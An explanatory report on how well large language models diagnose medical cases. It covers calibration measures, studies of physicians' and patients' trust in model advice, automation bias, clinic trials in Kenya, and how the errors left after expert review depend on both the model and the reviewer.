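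*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that models diagnosed rare blood diseases from admission records about as accurately as physicians did. A rare disease can still look just as textbooks describe it, and models have trained on textbooks. Cases in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong answer are probably harder, like the questions Kim and colleagues wrote to provoke fixation. In the blood disease study, the models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and having the model reason further did not restore it.

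Users may not notice that a case is unusual, and the model's answer may not indicate it. Maximin Lange, a researcher who tests models on medical cases, described this problem in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). He and his colleagues saw models give fluent recommendations for patients whose circumstances lay outside the models' training, with the same numerical confidence as for textbook cases.

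### Confidence in right and wrong answers

*Calibration* is the match between the confidence a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, assigning 90% confidence to 100 of its answers and 60% to the other 100. It is perfectly calibrated if 90 answers in the first group and 60 in the second are right.

The usual measure of miscalibration sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

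calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |confidenceᵢ − accuracyᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total. If only 70 of the 90% answers and 50 of the 60% answers had been right, the error would be 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10, or 15 percentage points.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help users find its errors. A second model that also got 150 of the 200 questions right, but claimed to be 75% sure every time, would be perfectly calibrated too. A doctor with time to check 100 answers could find 40 of the first model's 50 errors by checking the ones it was least sure of. With the second model, the doctor would have to pick answers at random and would find about 25.

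Omar (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five medical specialties. Each model had to state its confidence in every option. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
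| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

According to Omar, the difference between confidence in right and wrong answers ranged from 0.6% to 5.4%, though the study's averages imply a difference of 5.9 percentage points for Llama-3-70B. Four of the 12 models were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. GPT-4o's average confidence was below its accuracy, so it wasn't overconfident overall. But a difference of five points is too small for a doctor to use in deciding which answers to check.

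The probabilities the models assigned to answers may have been a better guide to which answers were right than the confidence they stated. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured confidence by the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, GPT-3.5's probability was higher for the right one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In Omar's study, GPT-3.5's stated confidence was slightly higher for wrong answers. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions, and Steyvers and colleagues chose theirs to cover a wide range of confidence, which makes right and wrong answers easier to separate.

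All of these models are old. The newest ones make fewer errors, but those errors can be just as hard to spot. GPT-6.2 Astra made few errors on Google's exam, but it repeated nearly all of them on every try. Checking whether repeated answers agree, a common substitute for stated confidence, would therefore have given almost no warning of them.

Models can signal doubt more often than they do by default. Lange and his colleagues designed BODHI, a framework that prompts a model to hedge and to ask for missing information. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that with BODHI, one model's rate of asking appropriate clarifying questions rose from less than 8% to 97%, and another's rose from zero to about 74%. The researchers have tested BODHI only on written cases, and it would be less useful if the models also asked questions when they already had enough information.

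### How good prose affects readers

Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much people trust models' answers. They showed 301 online participants in the United States questions along with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, while the models' probabilities were higher for the right one at least 75% of the time.

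Some participants saw explanations of different lengths. Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) made them more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of how sure the model was. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is fairly direct evidence for part of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues call epistemia, though it concerns length more than style.

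People also trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers much more accurately. They still didn't answer more questions correctly themselves, since they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. When participants rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

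Experts have the knowledge to check an explanation, so a longer one might help them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis.

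Spitzer and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that explanations help physicians find a model's errors. GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%). When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model about as often after reading its steps (30.4%) as after reading the plain diagnosis (30.6%). An analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but there was no significant effect among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

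The list of possible diagnoses misled radiologists the most. When its first item and the explanation were both wrong, they followed it 80% of the time, so offering alternatives evidently doesn't guarantee that readers will consider them. The list was only slightly longer than the step-by-step explanation, so length can't explain why the list misled them more.

### Physicians working with models

Physicians who use a good model often do worse than the model alone, though they should do at least as well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through as many of the six landmark cases described earlier as they could. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal resources. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. Physicians scored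 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored 92%.

The physicians with GPT-4 therefore often had access to better answers than they gave. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but these explanations remain untested, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such trials. Other trials found larger benefits. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 physicians open-ended questions about patient care, and those using GPT-4 scored higher. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a trial with 58 physicians in Pakistan, in which average scores were 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without. The model alone did even better overall, but physicians working with it beat it in about a third of the cases.

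Physicians can also trust a model too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. Since the advice contained these errors on only half of the cases, the drop on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

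Doctors can make the same error as a model without seeing its answer. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors interview simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations. In some of them, a tool based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors had the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors who couldn't see the suggestion were apparently misled by the same features of the case as the tool.

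A general warning to trust models less would help physicians who accept bad advice but harm those who already ignore good advice. Both need to know which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to signal this with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The advice was again wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw a traffic-light signal for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other models, and a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice.

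The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the note. Half of the advice was wrong, which made warnings especially valuable. They would probably help less with a model that seldom errs, particularly if the models that produce the ratings tend to make the same mistakes as that model.

### Patients using chatbots

Members of the public have less knowledge to correct a model with, and they also have to work out what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to imagine facing at home. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

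When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

Some of the loss happened because users left out important symptoms. Of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and users added more in only seven of these. Across all the conversations, the models still mentioned a relevant condition about 66% to 73% of the time. But only a third of their suggestions were correct, and users were not much better at picking out the right ones. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

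The models also responded differently to small changes in wording. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models date from 2024, but newer products also make dangerous errors. TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's health product on 60 scenarios, each written in 16 versions with different details, such as the patient's race or lack of insurance. It failed to direct users to emergency care in more than half of the serious cases. Researchers wrote the scenarios, so the failures can't be due to patients leaving out symptoms.

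A chatbot designed to take a history can do better. Google tested its medical chatbot AMIE with patients who came to a primary care clinic with urgent concerns. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). They did correct or add to as many as six. Having no safety stops among 98 patients is encouraging, but it is consistent with up to about 3% of such conversations needing one, and a physician won't be watching when people use a chatbot at home.

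### Trials in clinics

Adam Rodman, a researcher on Brodeur and colleagues' study of emergency patients, thinks the most obvious use for such models is to watch for doctors who are going in the wrong direction. He described this role to Narang (2026) as "a second set of eyes" in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult in this way. It runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red alert before they can continue.

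Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda, which runs the clinics, chose GPT-4o over a reasoning model for its speed, because clinicians find it hard to act on advice once they have explained the plan to the patient.

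The reviewers saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record keeping. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits, its grades showed larger reductions of 19% and 22%, which is a reason for caution about using models to evaluate work that models helped with. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI.

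*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same chain, with patients' outcomes as the main measure. The trial assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

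Experts judged that the tool did improve the clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but this may have had little effect on the outcome because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of it. The panel judged 716 of their 1,000 responses unjustified. Together, these figures imply that clinicians were wrong not to fully follow good advice in at least 439 cases.

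### Errors that remain after review

When an expert reviews a model's work, the model's own accuracy is only part of what matters. If a model makes errors in a fraction *e* of *N* cases and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of those errors, the number that remain is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose one model errs in 5% of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, so 30 of 50 remain. Another model errs in 8% of cases, but reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 24 of 80 remain. The less accurate model can therefore be the better choice. With these invented figures, it leaves fewer uncaught errors whenever reviewers catch more than 62.5% of its errors.

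Reviewers might catch more of a model's errors if its confidence indicates how likely it is to be right, or if its reasons are easy to check against the record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a model more as its answers become harder to verify. This makes shallow reasoning in polished prose a particular problem, because the prose hides the mistakes that would show the reasoning is shallow.

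Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants sometimes did. If they wrongly change 1% of the first model's correct answers, its total rises from 30 errors to about 40. If being more suspicious of the second model helps them catch more of its errors but also leads them to wrongly change 2% of its correct answers, its total rises from 24 to about 42, and the first model is the better choice again.

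Greater accuracy can also make up for poor review. A model that errs in 2% of 1,000 cases leaves 20 errors even if reviewers catch none. That is fewer than either of the other models leaves, before counting wrong corrections. So a hospital shouldn't choose a less accurate model just because its mistakes are easier to see. It should compare the errors that remain when its own staff use each model, especially the dangerous ones.

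Hospitals can't measure this from the errors that reviewers happen to report. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a tool that helped decide which surgical patients needed other doctors to help manage their care. The tool handled 6,193 cases, but physicians gave feedback on only 17% of them, and its published accuracy comes from that subset. A better method is to plant known errors in test cases, as the automation bias trial did, and to have experts independently review a random sample of real cases.

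The best model also depends on who reads its answers. If the first model makes 50 errors per 1,000 answers and the second makes 80, a patient at home who can't catch any of them may be safer with the first. Specialists who catch 40% of the first model's errors and 70% of the second's would miss 30 and 24, so they may be safer with the second.
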